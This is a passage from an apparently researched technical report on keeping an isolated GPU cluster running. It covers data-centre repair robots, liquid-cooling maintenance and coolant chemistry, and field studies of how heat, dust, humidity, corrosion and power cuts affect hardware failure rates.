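Robots would remove the need for the helper as well. Hong and colleagues at Microsoft propose five levels of automation for data-centre repair, adapted from those used for self-driving cars. Level 0 is fully manual, and Levels 1 to 4 are increasingly automated.

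| Level | Who does the work | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Skilled technicians, by hand | Most repairs today |
| 1 | Technicians using automated tools | Microsoft's cleaning machine on its own |
| 2 | Machines do particular tasks under supervision or remote control | Meta's trials of cable-swapping robots |
| 3 | Machines complete whole tasks with limited supervision | Microsoft's aim for its transceiver robots |
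| 4 | Machines do every repair without supervision | Microsoft's long-term goal |

Microsoft has built two robots for fibre links. One is an arm with a thin gripper that slides between cables, moves them gently apart and unplugs a transceiver by its pull tab. The other separates the transceiver from its cable, inspects and cleans both, and reconnects them. Together, the robots take a few minutes. If the cleaning robot can't confirm that everything is clean, it calls for a person. The arm could also fit a spare transceiver, but Hong and colleagues have not tried to automate laying new fibre.

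The variety of hardware caused the most trouble. Large data centres contain dozens of transceiver designs that differ in the shape, stiffness and colour of the part a person would grip. Hong and colleagues want manufacturers to standardise them. Better parts can also reduce the work. According to Capacity, Microsoft plans to use a 3M fibre connector that needs less frequent cleaning and inspection. Neither standardised designs nor better parts help an owner who has to keep existing hardware.

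Microsoft has since moved on to harder tasks. Its robotics team reports on its *CRAFT* web page that a robot removed and replaced every connector on a switch from a GB200 rack. In another demonstration, one arm parted tangled cables with a chopstick-like tool while a second arm plugged in a transceiver. The team says its connector work has a high success rate but gives no number.

*Industrial Dexterity Benchmark* (He, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a robot that had to unplug one fibre connector, brush it against a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The researchers trained it on about 100 demonstrations of each phase by a person operating the arm remotely, then tested six combinations of cameras and sensors 48 times each. With the best combination, the robot both grasped and reinserted the connector in 76% of trials, compared with 36% when it used only the camera on its wrist.

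The test was easier than real maintenance. Every other port on the board was empty because the two-fingered gripper was too clumsy to work among neighbouring cables. The connector also held one fibre instead of eight or more.

For comparison, Turyshev calculates that in a robot-maintained data centre in orbit, at most about one operation in a thousand can still need outside help after the robots have tried again, changed tools or handed the job to another robot. With a 76% success rate, five attempts would meet that target if failed attempts did no harm and each new attempt had the same chance of success. Neither condition is likely to hold, because a failed attempt can bend a connector and make the next one harder, and whatever caused the first failure will probably cause another.

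### Robots in working data centres

Meta has gone further towards using robots routinely. TechRepublic, citing a WIRED investigation, reports that Meta has been testing two two-armed robots on network cables at an Iowa data centre since June 2025. Robots at an Ohio data centre reseat components, and a third type of arm is being trained to switch servers off and on. One worker told WIRED that a successful cable robot could take over up to 80% of the work in some jobs. The cable robots are still slower than technicians and work under supervision, and Meta has acknowledged internally that its robots can't handle the dense cabling of GB300 racks.

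Meta already routinely uses robots for simpler jobs. They move heavy racks and track inventory at sites including Iowa and Virginia, according to Novara Media's *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*. The inventory robots have trouble with corners and cables, and their greyscale cameras can't tell a green status light from a red one.

Helen Oleynikova, who runs the start-up Exclaim Robotics, told WIRED that the field has produced "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution". She has an interest in saying so, because her company has raised $4.95 million to build robots that clean optics, reconnect cables and replace drives (Oladimeji, 2026). But her description fits what Meta's workers told WIRED about the repair trials.

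Other companies have announced plans for robots or automated a different stage of the work. ServerNews' *Hyperscale Data откроет «школу» для роботов-гуманоидов в собственном ЦОД* (2026) reports that the American company Hyperscale Data intends to put humanoid robots in its Michigan data centre. Hong and colleagues think the humanoid shape is a poor choice for most of this work because human hands are already too big for a densely cabled rack. NVIDIA and the manufacturer Foxconn use specialised robots to help assemble GB300 systems, according to ServerNews' *«Машины, которые делают машины»* (2026). A factory can present every part in the same position, but a repair robot has to reach a failed part behind whatever cables are in the way.

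Robots also need maintenance. Meta's robots lose working time while their batteries recharge, and staff have to move some of them between buildings. Hong and colleagues build their robots from small modules with shared parts to make them easier to repair, and they say they don't want today's data-centre technicians to become robot technicians. Lee gives the example of a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow has worn out. A site cut off from server parts would probably have trouble getting a replacement motor too.

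Robots make most sense where there is enough work to keep them busy and people are available to retrieve them when they get stuck. The example cluster meets neither condition. With only a few dozen repairs a year, its robots would be idle most of the time, and each would need spare parts, software for every type of connector in the building, and someone to retrieve it. One person with hand tools and AI guidance would be cheaper and could do a wider range of repairs than the robots Meta was testing in 2026.

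## Liquid cooling and the upkeep it needs

The earlier estimate of a small cluster's repair work leaves out its cooling. A broken fan in an air-cooled cluster usually affects one server, but many servers in a liquid-cooled cluster share the same coolant, so neglecting it can eventually stop all of them.

### Why dense racks need liquid

An air-cooled DGX B300 server has eight GPUs and uses 14.5 kilowatts. According to NVIDIA, its fans move about 42 cubic metres of air a minute at 70% of full speed. At that rate, the air warms by about 17°C as it passes through the server.

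Racks of 72 GPUs produce far more heat in one place. NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the DGX GB200 gives about 120 kilowatts per rack. The newer Vera Rubin rack can draw 227 kilowatts, according to NVIDIA documents and Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*. To cool it with air at the same temperature rise, fans would have to push about 11 cubic metres a second through a rack front of roughly 1.3 square metres, so the air would travel at 30 kilometres an hour, and faster in the narrow gaps between components. About 350 litres of liquid coolant a minute can remove the same heat if the coolant warms by 10°C.

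Many liquid-cooled racks also need air cooling. Lenovo lists 118 kilowatts of liquid cooling and 18 kilowatts of air cooling for its GB300 rack, so the owner has to maintain both systems. Vera Rubin racks have no fans, according to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*, but the building still needs a separate air-cooling loop for supporting equipment.

### From the chip to the outside air

In a Vera Rubin rack, heat leaves the chips in five stages:

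1. A cold plate, a metal block with channels inside, sits on each chip. Coolant enters at up to 45°C and leaves at about 55°C. It is 75% water and 25% propylene glycol, a liquid that also goes into antifreeze.
2. Hoses and quick-disconnect fittings join the cold plates to manifolds, the pipes that run up and down the rack.
3. A coolant distribution unit pumps the coolant round, filters it and passes its heat to a second loop of water. The two liquids never mix. Some units serve one rack and others serve a whole row.
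4. The second loop, called the facility loop, carries the heat out of the building.
5. Outdoors, a dry cooler blows air over coils of warm water, much like a car radiator. If the air is too hot for this, a chiller, which works like a refrigerator, has to cool the water.

A Supermicro datasheet gives 1,100 watts for each liquid-cooled B300 GPU, enough to heat half a kilogram of copper by almost 6°C a second. If the coolant stopped flowing, the GPUs would have to slow down and then switch off within seconds.

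### What goes wrong when upkeep stops

Little public data exists on how often these loops fail. The two cooling faults that Salpekar and colleagues list are weak evidence about neglected loops, especially because the servers were probably air-cooled. This section therefore relies on guidance for operators. The most detailed is *Guidelines for Using Propylene Glycol-Based Heat Transfer Fluids in Liquid Cooled Racks*, a draft by Yaroch and Miller for the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes open hardware designs. It covers only the inner loop, and Yaroch works for Dow, which sells this kind of coolant.

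The table combines their advice with a service manual from the cooling company Vertiv (2025) and the leak procedure in NVIDIA's *Base Command Manager Integration with Building Management System*. Some entries, mainly those for cold plates and trapped air, are inferences from how the loop works.

| Problem | Warning sign | Usual check | Skill and supplies | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | Sensor alarm or falling coolant level | Continuous | Basic plumbing, new fittings, matching coolant | A server, a rack or a row, depending on the place |
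| Clogged filter | Rising pressure difference across the filter | Continuous, with more frequent changes in a new loop | Little skill, new cartridges | Nothing at first if the filter is on a side branch, otherwise every rack on the loop |
| Clogged cold plate | One GPU hotter than its neighbours | Continuous | Careful removal and flushing, or a new plate | One server |
| Corrosion | More than 2 parts per million of dissolved copper or iron | Yearly, in a laboratory | Expert diagnosis, new coolant and parts | Single servers at first, then every rack on the loop |
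| Microbial growth | Cloudy coolant, or glycol below about 25% | Every three months | Skilled cleaning and a complete refill | Every rack on the loop |
| Depleted additives | Acidity (pH) outside the range 8.0–10.5 | pH every three months, additives yearly | The supplier's additives and advice, or new coolant | Nothing at first, then as for corrosion |
| Trapped air | Noise or unsteady flow | After each filling or opening of the loop | Little skill, a vent to release the air | One server, or every rack if air reaches the pumps |
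| Pump failure | Alarm or falling flow | Continuous, plus planned servicing | Moderate skill, a new pump | Nothing while a second pump works, then every rack on the unit |
| Sensor failure | A reading that disagrees with the others | Planned servicing | An inspection and a new sensor | Whatever a false alarm switches off |

### Coolant chemistry

The coolant needs glycol to stop microbes from growing and corrosion inhibitors to protect the metal. Every three months, somebody measures the pH with a meter or paper strips, measures the glycol with a handheld refractometer, and looks for cloudiness or particles. A beginner could do these checks with an AI's instructions. The yearly analysis is harder to replace because it measures the inhibitors, dissolved metals and impurities, and Yaroch and Miller want the coolant's supplier to run the laboratory or recommend one.

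Topping up a leaking loop with water soon dilutes the coolant too much. The guidelines allow 24–29% glycol, so if the coolant starts at 25%, replacing 4% of it with pure water brings it down to the lower limit. The water also has to be very clean, because calcium and magnesium leave scale on the cold plates, and chloride and sulphate cause corrosion. Household water softeners remove calcium and magnesium but not necessarily chloride and sulphate. Distilled water would probably do, and a site could make its own.

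The inhibitors would be the hardest part of the coolant for a site to make. Each supplier has its own mixture, and Yaroch and Miller tell owners to use only the supplier's additives, dosed according to the exact volume of the loop, because too much can also do harm. An owner without the supplier's help would do better to replace all the coolant from stock. The guidelines treat a loop of more than 250 US gallons (about 950 litres) as large, and five standard drums would refill a loop of that volume. Stored coolant has a limited shelf life that depends on the product.

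Yaroch and Miller write that coolant life varies a great deal, that suppliers usually don't guarantee it, and that owners should replace coolant that no longer meets the limits. NVIDIA writes that the operator fills the loop once and it runs closed "for the life of the facility". That fairly describes how little water the loop consumes, but it makes the loop sound easier to maintain than Yaroch and Miller do.

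A clean, sealed loop could plausibly run for a year without chemical upkeep, and perhaps for several. Fresh coolant protects copper well. In the recommended test, it must keep corrosion below about five thousandths of a millimetre a year at 88°C, with added salts and air bubbling through, which is harsher than a sealed loop. The check intervals also suggest that healthy coolant changes over months rather than days. A loop filled with tap water, or opened repeatedly for repairs, might fail much sooner.

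New loops need the most attention. Welding and machining leave metal debris in the pipes, so Yaroch and Miller expect frequent filter changes at first, starting with a coarse 50-micron filter and moving to finer ones of 5 to 25 microns. They prefer a side branch that filters 5–15% of the flow at a time, because a clogged filter there doesn't block the main loop. Reusable metal filters are also acceptable, and would suit a site with no supply of cartridges. A site that loses its cooling experts after the first few months will already have filtered out most of the debris.

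Coolant also deteriorates when it stands still. Vertiv warns in the manual for one of its cooling units that sediment settles in idle fluid and prevents a protective oxide layer from forming inside the tubes. Long power cuts would therefore harm the cooling loop as well as stop the servers. If an operator leaves dead servers in place, keeping coolant flowing through them or disconnecting them is probably better than letting liquid stagnate in their branches of the loop.

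### Leaks, pumps and false alarms

NVIDIA's GB200 racks have leak sensors in each tray, along the rack's pipes, and in the distribution units and pipes that serve the row. A leak in one compute tray shuts down that tray and its four GPUs, which can also stop the rest of a job when the GPUs work as a linked group. If the leak is at rack level, the controls cut power to the whole rack and close its coolant valves. If it is at row level, they cut power to every rack in the row and stop its distribution unit, which shuts down 576 GPUs in a row of eight racks.

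Somebody then has to look at the hardware even if the alarm was false, since NVIDIA calls for an on-site inspection after a sensor fault. If nobody is available, the hardware would stay off, or an AI with access to the controls could switch it back on without an inspection. Without a camera, the AI might not be able to tell a bad sensor from coolant dripping near a rack's 50-volt power bar.

Finding a leak and tightening or replacing a fitting takes ordinary plumbing skill, but repairing the servers can cause new leaks. TechSpot notes that replacing a server or GPU can mean opening a sealed coolant loop. Quick-disconnect fittings with dripless seals reduce the risk of a leak, but they don't help a technician who has to take a cold plate off a GPU. This makes it harder to build working servers out of broken ones when they are liquid-cooled.

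Pumps usually come in pairs. Vertiv's unit for a single rack has two, and one can do the work if the other fails. It also has duplicate power supplies and duplicate sensors for the most important temperature readings. At the pump failure rate assumed earlier, a single pump has a 26% chance of failing within three years, and the chance of losing both is about 7%. If somebody replaces a failed pump within a week, the chance of losing both drops to about 0.1%. These figures assume that the pumps fail independently, but dirty coolant could wear out both.

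Manufacturers expect to supply the replacements. Vertiv tells owners to contact it about spare parts, and Asetek's *InRackCDU Maintenance Manual* divides a distribution unit into packages that owners can ship back to Asetek for repair or replacement. But pumps and valves are much easier to substitute than GPUs. Vertiv's unit connects to its pipes through 1.5-inch sanitary flanges, a standard fitting that breweries and dairies also use. A competent plumber could probably connect a pump from another industry if its metals and seals suited the coolant. A repair that used brass with too much zinc, or sealing materials that leave sulphate in the coolant, could restore the flow but cause corrosion.

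### Whether a hot site needs chillers

NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in early 2026 that with water at 45°C, "no water chillers are necessary for data centers", according to Network World's *Raising the temp on liquid cooling* (2026). However, NVIDIA's director of data-centre cooling allows for chillers during perhaps 1% of the year in some climates. NVIDIA also warns in its planning guidance that a site in Arizona may need some extra cooling for much of the year and mechanical cooling, such as chillers, in the hottest conditions.

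A dry cooler cannot make water colder than the outdoor air. If it brings the facility water to within 6°C of the outdoor temperature, and the coolant leaving the distribution unit is another 4°C warmer, the coolant reaches the racks at 45°C on a 35°C day. That is the Vera Rubin limit, so dry coolers alone are not enough in hotter weather.

When it is 45°C outdoors, a dry cooler alone would deliver coolant to the racks at 55°C, 10°C above their limit. Even perfect heat exchangers could only cool it to 45°C, the limit itself. To keep the racks within that limit, the facility water must enter at 41°C, and it returns at about 51°C. The dry cooler can't cool the water below 51°C, so it contributes nothing and the chiller has to remove all the heat.

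For 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs, that heat is about 3.2 megawatts. The blog manishklach estimates that chillers use 0.3–0.5 kilowatts of electricity for each kilowatt of heat they remove, which would be 1 to 1.6 megawatts here. That estimate assumes much colder water, so the real figure should be lower. The site would still need enough chillers for the full load and somebody who could maintain their compressors and refrigerant. If the chillers failed on such an afternoon, the whole cluster would have to slow down or stop.

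Running the cluster more slowly might work. At half power, the two temperature gaps would roughly halve, and the coolant would arrive at 50°C. That is over NVIDIA's limit, but the GPUs might tolerate it at half power. The loop's materials should too, since Yaroch and Miller expect normal operation between 40 and 60°C. The cluster could return to full power at night if the air cooled to 35°C. In dry air, evaporating water is another way to avoid chillers. NVIDIA puts the water use of conventional cooling towers at about 2.6 million US gallons per megawatt a year, which would be almost 90,000 litres a day for this cluster.

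Older racks need extra cooling at much lower outdoor temperatures. The same blog gives a coolant limit of 30–35°C for GB300 racks. With the same 10°C gap, dry coolers alone would stop being enough at 20–25°C outdoors.

ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, sets the standard classes for facility water. Lenovo explains that the number in a class such as W17 or W45 is the water's maximum temperature in degrees Celsius. NVIDIA's 45°C limit applies instead to the coolant on the other side of the distribution unit. Facility water at the top of class W45 would deliver coolant at about 49°C, which is too hot for a Vera Rubin rack at full power.

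### Air-cooled machines as an alternative

An owner who expects to lose all liquid-cooling expertise could choose air-cooled machines from the start. These have no coolant to test, and a failed fan affects one server. The building's air conditioning still needs regular maintenance. Vertiv's *Liebert PDX and PCW Installer/User Guide* calls for at least monthly and six-monthly maintenance, including cleaning coils and drains and changing filters. Most of the work is easy to teach, except for refrigeration repairs.

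With air cooling, the owner would have to accept older GPUs. NVIDIA's newest eight-GPU design, the HGX Rubin NVL8, draws about 24 kilowatts and requires liquid cooling, according to 2CRSi's *NVIDIA Rubin vs Blackwell*. By the manufacturers' peak figures for inference, which may not be strictly comparable, matching one Vera Rubin rack would take 25 air-cooled servers with B300s, the previous generation. These would contain 200 GPUs instead of 72 and use about 360 kilowatts instead of 227. Their fans would move almost 18 cubic metres of air a second, along with any dust the filters let through. More machines would also mean more failures to repair, though each would remove only 4% of the capacity.

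Air cooling is much less attractive in a hot climate. The DGX B300 needs intake air at 30°C or below, so when it is 45°C outdoors, the building must cool the air by at least 15°C. Even on a 33°C day, the air-cooled servers would need refrigeration or evaporative cooling, while the Vera Rubin racks in the earlier example could still rely on dry coolers alone.

Some designs combine the two approaches. Google Cloud describes a system called Brazos that cools up to 60 kilowatts per rack with liquid and can be installed in an older building with ordinary air handling. Supermicro (2025) offers units of 180 and 240 kilowatts that need no facility water. These designs remove one water loop and its pipes, but the owner must still maintain the coolant and cool the air in the room.

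Air-cooled servers are probably the safer choice for a small site with a mild climate and no cooling experts, because their cooling faults tend to stay small and someone with little training can fix most of them. A Vera Rubin cluster might well be easier to keep running at a hot site with a competent plumber and a few drums of spare coolant, provided it could slow down on the hottest afternoons.

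## Field tests of heat, dust, humidity and unstable power

The failure rates in the earlier calculations come from cool, clean buildings with steady power, and an unsupported site may lack all three conditions. Researchers and operators have measured the effects of worse conditions, but mostly on ordinary servers well before 2025. Their results are a better guide to how much each stress multiplies the failure rate than to how many GPUs it would destroy.

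### Heat

Heat speeds up slow damage such as corrosion and the drift of metal atoms along a chip's wiring. Engineers often estimate the effect with the Arrhenius equation, which gives the ratio of the failure rates at two temperatures:

ratio = e^[(*E* / *k*) × (1/*T*₁ − 1/*T*₂)]

Here *T*₁ is the normal temperature and *T*₂ the higher one, both in kelvin, *k* is Boltzmann's constant, and *E* is the energy needed to start the damaging process. *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters* (Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues, 2016) gives a value of *E* for hard disks. With that value, warming a disk from 20 to 30°C multiplies its failure rate by 1.8.

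Disks in real data centres were much less sensitive than that. El-Sayed, Stefanovici and colleagues (2012), in *Temperature Management in Data Centers*, examined the replacement of about 270,000 disks in 19 Google data centres between 2007 and 2009. For each of ten combinations of disk model and data centre, they fitted a straight line to the failures below 50°C. The median increase in the failure rate was about 2% per degree, so ten extra degrees would add about a fifth. But in three combinations hotter disks failed less often, and in one, ten extra degrees would have doubled the rate.

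Heat had no clear effect on memory errors or whole-server failures. Uncorrectable memory errors at Google did not rise consistently with temperature, even though some of the data covered 15 to 60°C. At Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, hotter servers failed no more often than cooler ones within a range of about 22 to 38°C. El-Sayed and colleagues think that other causes, such as rough handling of equipment, may outweigh the effect of heat, and they do not conclude that heat is harmless.

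They also suspected that temperature changes do more harm than a high average temperature. Google's disks were more likely to develop unreadable sectors when their temperature varied more, and this effect was more consistent than that of average temperature. In one Los Alamos system, the half of the servers with the more variable temperatures had significantly more outages. However, a later regression on the same system found no significant link between temperature variation and hardware failures.

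Sudden overheating looks much more dangerous than steady warmth. In nearly a decade of published failure logs from Los Alamos, a server was about 40 times as likely as usual to have a hardware failure on the day after a fan failed, and about seven times as likely over the following month. Some of these fans may have stopped because of another fault in the same server, such as a bad power supply, so heat may not explain the whole increase. Chiller failures are better evidence because chillers are outside the servers. After a chiller failed, hardware failures were about nine times as likely over the next day and six times as likely over the next month.

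Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that failures clustered in particular places on all of the supercomputers it compared. Its GPU supercomputer, Titan, was the only one where hotter parts may have failed more often. This fits the earlier finding that GPUs at the top of Titan's cabinets failed more often, if the air was warmer there. Titan's GPUs used a different kind of memory from today's HBM, so these results don't show how sensitive HBM is to heat.

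Heat can also slow a computer without damaging it. Meta's Llama 3 training slowed by 1–2% at midday, and the GPUs ran faster again once the air cooled. El-Sayed and colleagues tested a server in a heated chamber, and its processor and memory did not slow down even when the air reached 55°C. Some disks, however, lost 5–10% of their speed, and occasionally 30%, starting at air temperatures as low as 40°C. The server's power use rose by up to 50% between 30 and 40°C, almost entirely because its fans sped up.

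A modern GPU server would probably start to slow down at a lower air temperature than that old server did, because each of its chips produces far more heat. Hot spots make the problem worse, since a few hot servers could slow an entire training job. In the data centres that El-Sayed and colleagues studied, the hottest 1% of machines or disks were at least 8–10°C hotter than the typical one.

### Desert air in New Mexico

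Dust coats heat sinks, blocks airflow and gets between the ends of optical fibres, but ASHRAE's *Gaseous and Particulate Contamination Guidelines for Data Centers* (2009) describes most dust as harmless to electronics.

Intel tested servers in heat, dust and uncontrolled humidity in a trailer in New Mexico from October 2007 to August 2008. It divided about 900 working servers between two compartments. One recirculated its air through ordinary air conditioning. The other drew in outside air at up to 32°C without humidity control, through a household-grade filter that stopped only large particles. Dust soon covered the servers in the second compartment.

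According to the trade publication Data Center Knowledge, 4.46% of the servers cooled with outside air failed, compared with 2.45% in the air-conditioned compartment and 3.83% in Intel's main data centre at the site. Cooling with outside air used 74% less power.

Each compartment held 448 servers, so the two percentages correspond to 20 and 11 failures. The best estimate is that dusty outside air multiplied failures by 1.8, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly be anything from a small reduction to almost four times as many failures. The failure rate with outside air was only about 16% higher than in the main data centre.

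The trial was also short and the desert air mostly dry, whereas corrosion needs time and usually moisture. Intel was evidently satisfied with outside-air cooling, since *Extremely Energy-Efficient, High-Density Data Centers* (2015) describes data-centre space that the company was by then routinely cooling this way. But Intel had technicians who could clean or replace whatever failed.

GPU servers would take in much more dust than Intel's did, because they need more air. At the fan speed given earlier, 128 DGX B300 servers would move about 7.7 million cubic metres of air a day. If all of it came from outdoors and carried 100 micrograms of dust per cubic metre, the servers would take in about three-quarters of a kilogram of dust a day. Much of it would pass through, but some would stick to the heat sinks and build up.

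### How salty dust causes short circuits

Dry dust conducts electricity poorly, but salt in the dust absorbs water from the air and dissolves above a certain humidity, which depends on the type of salt. The film of salt water can carry current between two conductors a fraction of a millimetre apart. This current can make a circuit malfunction and can also move metal from one conductor towards the other until the metal bridges the gap.

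In *Characterization, Prevention and Removal of Particulate Matter on Printed Circuit Boards*, Singh, Ruch and colleagues developed a way to measure this threshold from less than a milligram of dust. They wash a dirty circuit board, concentrate the liquid, and dry drops of it across the gaps between two interlocking metal combs. They then raise the humidity in steps and measure the current between the combs. Table salt dissolves at about 75% relative humidity, ammonium nitrate, which is common in urban pollution, at 62%, and magnesium nitrate at 53%.

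They used the method to explain why dozens of power supplies had failed within a short time in an American data centre. Every failed unit worked when tested in the laboratory. The dust on them began to conduct at 52% humidity and dissolved at 64%, while humidity in the data centre averaged 70%. The salt in the dust, mostly magnesium chloride, had come from the building's humidifiers. The failures stopped after the operator started purifying the humidifier water.

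At a site without spare parts, an owner who assumed those power supplies were dead would have thrown away dozens of good ones. Drying and cleaning would have fixed them, at least until the salt corroded something. An AI adviser could suggest this, but it would need humidity data, because dust is almost the only visible sign of the fault.

ASHRAE's general rule is to keep humidity below 60%. That would not have fully protected the power supplies, because their dust started to conduct at 52%.

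### Corrosive gas and sea air

Sulphur-containing gases from industry and burning fuel corrode metal. They turn exposed copper into copper sulphide, which can creep across a circuit board and short-circuit it. They also corrode the silver in tiny resistors until the circuit breaks, which could be why Titan's resistors failed. Moisture speeds up the corrosion of copper but not of silver, so keeping a room dry helps protect only the copper.

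A site can test for corrosion by leaving strips of copper and silver in the room for a month, then having a laboratory measure the layer of corrosion on them. ASHRAE now advises every data centre to do this twice a year. The 2009 guidelines allow up to 300 ångströms (30 billionths of a metre) of corrosion a month on either metal.

Corrosion can break hardware even at sites that meet this limit. IBM collected measurements from 31 data centres where corrosion had already broken hardware. Silver corroded at less than 300 ångströms a month in eight of them, including four where the rate was below 200. Those four would also have met the stricter silver limit of 200 in Supermicro's *General Data Center Environmental Specifications*.

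Sea air combines salt with damp. ASHRAE's *Study of the Corrosion Impact on Information Technology Equipment in Data Centers* (2024), a call for research proposals, describes corrosion measurements at 59 coastal sites. Fifty of them, all within 15 miles (24 km) of the sea, reported failures from corrosion. The other nine reported none, and all nine used enhanced air cleaning to remove both particles and gases. People are more likely to measure corrosion where they already suspect it, so failures are probably less common at coastal sites in general than these figures suggest. Still, the absence of failures at all nine sites is good evidence that cleaning the air works.

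Ordinary filters may not be enough on the coast. A Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam had high indoor levels of chlorine despite two stages of filtration. Indoor humidity crossed 60% often enough in one October to wet and dry any salt at least 46 times. ASHRAE wrote in 2024 that no guidelines existed for safe conditions in data centres near the sea, and that it was commissioning research to produce some.

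### Humidity in Microsoft's data centres

In the largest field study of humidity, Manousakis and colleagues compared more than a million disks in nine Microsoft data centres over periods of 18 months to four years. Some centres used chillers, which hold temperature and humidity steady. Others blew in filtered outside air and, in hot dry weather, cooled it by evaporating water into it.

| Conditions inside | Data centres | Disks failing per year |
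|---|---|---|
| Dry, cool or hot | 5 | 1.5–2.3% |
| Hot and humid | 4 | 3.1–5.4% |

The average rate in the humid data centres was about 2.4 times that in the dry ones. Neither heat alone nor outside air alone seemed to explain the difference, because the two hot, dry sites had rates of only 2.0% and 2.3%, and a site that used outside air in a cold region had a rate of 1.8%. The sites also differed in other ways, including some of their disk models, so the ratio is only a rough measure of the effect of humidity.

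The kinds of failure also suggest that moisture damages disks. A disk's moving parts sit in a closed case, but its circuit board and connector are exposed to the air. In one humid data centre, faults in the board or connection made up 66% of disk failures, compared with 33% at a hot, dry site. Technicians found corrosion on the failed disks.

Most of that damage took more than a year to appear. Few disks at the humid site failed in their first summer. In their second summer, they failed at four to five times the earlier rate for three months, and the rate stayed higher afterwards. Intel's ten-month trial would have ended before such a rise in failures, even in a damp climate.

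GPU servers usually have solid-state drives, which have no moving parts but have exposed electronics. The hottest parts of a running server have some protection from humidity, because the relative humidity of air falls as it warms. If air enters at 25°C and 80% humidity and warms by 17°C, it leaves at about 31%. Manousakis and colleagues estimate that moving the disks from the front of the servers to the back would have lowered one humid site's failure rate from 3.1% to 2.7%.

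A server loses this protection when it is switched off. If a site leaves its broken servers in damp, salty air, the spare parts in them may corrode before they are needed. A long power cut exposes every server in the same way.

### Power cuts and surges

A surge can put more voltage across a part than its insulation can withstand. A power cut stops the fans while the chips are still hot, and the parts then contract as they cool. When the electricity returns, current rushes into every power supply, and a part that was already weak may not start again. Data that the server was writing when the power failed may also be incomplete.

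In the Los Alamos logs, hardware failures were roughly five to ten times as likely in the month after a power cut, a surge, or a failure of a server's power supply or the backup power system as in an ordinary month. After power cuts, failures of circuit boards and power supplies rose most, by 16 to 20 times. Memory failures rose fivefold after cuts and almost fourteenfold after surges. Processors did not clearly fail more often after any of these events.

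About a quarter of the affected servers needed unplanned hardware maintenance within a month of a power cut or surge. Some of that work may have been precautionary, or may have fixed old faults that the restart exposed. Still, in a 128-server cluster, a quarter is 32 servers needing attention at once, about as many as the site would expect to lose in a bad year.

If GPU servers behave like those at Los Alamos, the chips would mostly survive but the boards around them would not, which would be bad for an owner without spare baseboards. If a power cut raised permanent losses fivefold for a month, from the normal 2% to 10%, the 128-server cluster would lose about ten extra servers per cut. This estimate is probably too high, because the Los Alamos figures count all hardware failures, including those that a restart might fix.

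Power cuts also cause software failures, which spare parts cannot fix. At Los Alamos, software failures were 45 times as likely as usual in the week after a cut, and many were in the storage and file systems. Training is particularly vulnerable to these failures because its checkpoints are in storage. An AI running the cluster could repair a damaged file system or go back to an older checkpoint, provided it was not itself running on the servers that had gone down.

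Batteries can cover a short power cut or give the cluster time to shut down safely. The 128 servers would need about 300 kilowatt-hours to run at full power for ten minutes, long enough to save a checkpoint, and more to run the cooling. But backup power systems can fail too, and batteries wear out within years. After backup power systems failed at Los Alamos, circuit boards were 27 times as likely as usual to fail in the following month.

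### Power swings from training

The training workload can also disturb the power supply. Because the GPUs calculate and pause in step, their power use rises and falls together. During Llama 3's training, Meta saw its data centre's power demand change almost instantly by tens of megawatts. The power-smoothing system that slowed recovery in Meta's later 98,000-GPU test deals with these swings.

The example cluster would draw about 1.8 megawatts, so swings in its demand would barely affect a large public grid. But if the site ran on its own two-megawatt generator, a job crash could remove most of the generator's load in under a second, and the voltage and frequency would drift until the engine adjusted. In the worst case, protective equipment would disconnect the servers, cutting off their power.

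The operator could smooth the load with batteries, start the servers a few at a time, or keep the GPUs busy with useless arithmetic during pauses, which wastes fuel. Inference on separate servers causes smaller swings in the total load because the servers' power peaks partly cancel out.

### How much faster a cluster would decline

The multipliers from these tests can be applied to the scenario in which a well-run cluster of 128 servers permanently loses 2% of them a month.

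| Conditions | Multiplier and its source | Servers left after 1 year | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cool, clean, steady power | 1 | 100 | 62 |
| 10°C warmer | 1.2, disks at Google | 96 | 53 |
| Dusty, dry outside air | 1.8, servers in Intel's trial | 82 | 34 |
| Hot, humid outside air | 2.4, disks at Microsoft | 71 | 22 |
| A power cut every month | 5, servers at Los Alamos | 36 | 3 |

None of these multipliers comes from GPU servers, and the last is the least certain. The first few power cuts would probably destroy the weakest parts, so later cuts would do less damage. Even if that multiplier is much too high, frequent power cuts look like the most harmful of these stresses and moderate warmth the least.

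The stresses can also make each other worse. Salty dust damages boards only in damp air, which itself does more damage when the boards are dirty. A GPU whose heat sink is clogged with dust can overheat on a warm day. A site with several of these problems could therefore lose hardware faster than any single row of the table suggests.

### Filters, warmer air and sealed rooms

Filters are the cheapest protection against dust. ASHRAE recommends a medium-grade filter for the air circulating in the room and a finer one for air coming in from outside. Singh and colleagues add that diesel soot needs a much finer grade. Anybody can change a filter, but the site needs a stock of them, and a clogged one restricts airflow to the servers. Ordinary filters don't remove gases, so those require chemical filters, which eventually lose their effect and need replacing.

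Warming damp air lowers its relative humidity. Air at 25°C and 80% relative humidity falls to about 60% when heated to 30°C, and Microsoft's outside-air sites do this by mixing in warm exhaust from the servers. Manousakis and colleagues suggest running humid data centres somewhat hotter in summer instead of cooling them with added moisture. The weak effect of heat in Google's records supports this, although 30°C is already the limit for air entering a DGX B300.

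A closed room that recirculates its air keeps out most dust, salt and gas, because only a little air has to come in from outside. Air conditioning or liquid cooling must then remove the heat, and someone has to maintain that equipment. Fanless liquid-cooled racks suit such a room well because very little air passes over their circuit boards. Sealing the computers in dry nitrogen, as Microsoft did in its underwater trials, also removes oxygen and moisture, but nobody can then open a server without breaking the seal.

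## Trials of sealed computers that nobody can repair

### Containers that nobody opens

Microsoft's underwater trials tested an idea that one of its engineers had published a decade earlier. *An Architecture for Modular Data Centers* (Hamilton, 2007) proposed packing a thousand or more servers into a shipping container and never opening it. The manufacturer would assemble and test everything at the factory, and the site would supply only power, chilled water and a network connection. When a server fails, software moves its work to another and the failed machine stays where it is, an approach engineers call "fail-in-place". A container with 50 failed servers out of 1,000 still has 95% of its capacity. After three years, or perhaps five, the owner returns the container to the manufacturer, which refills it with current hardware.

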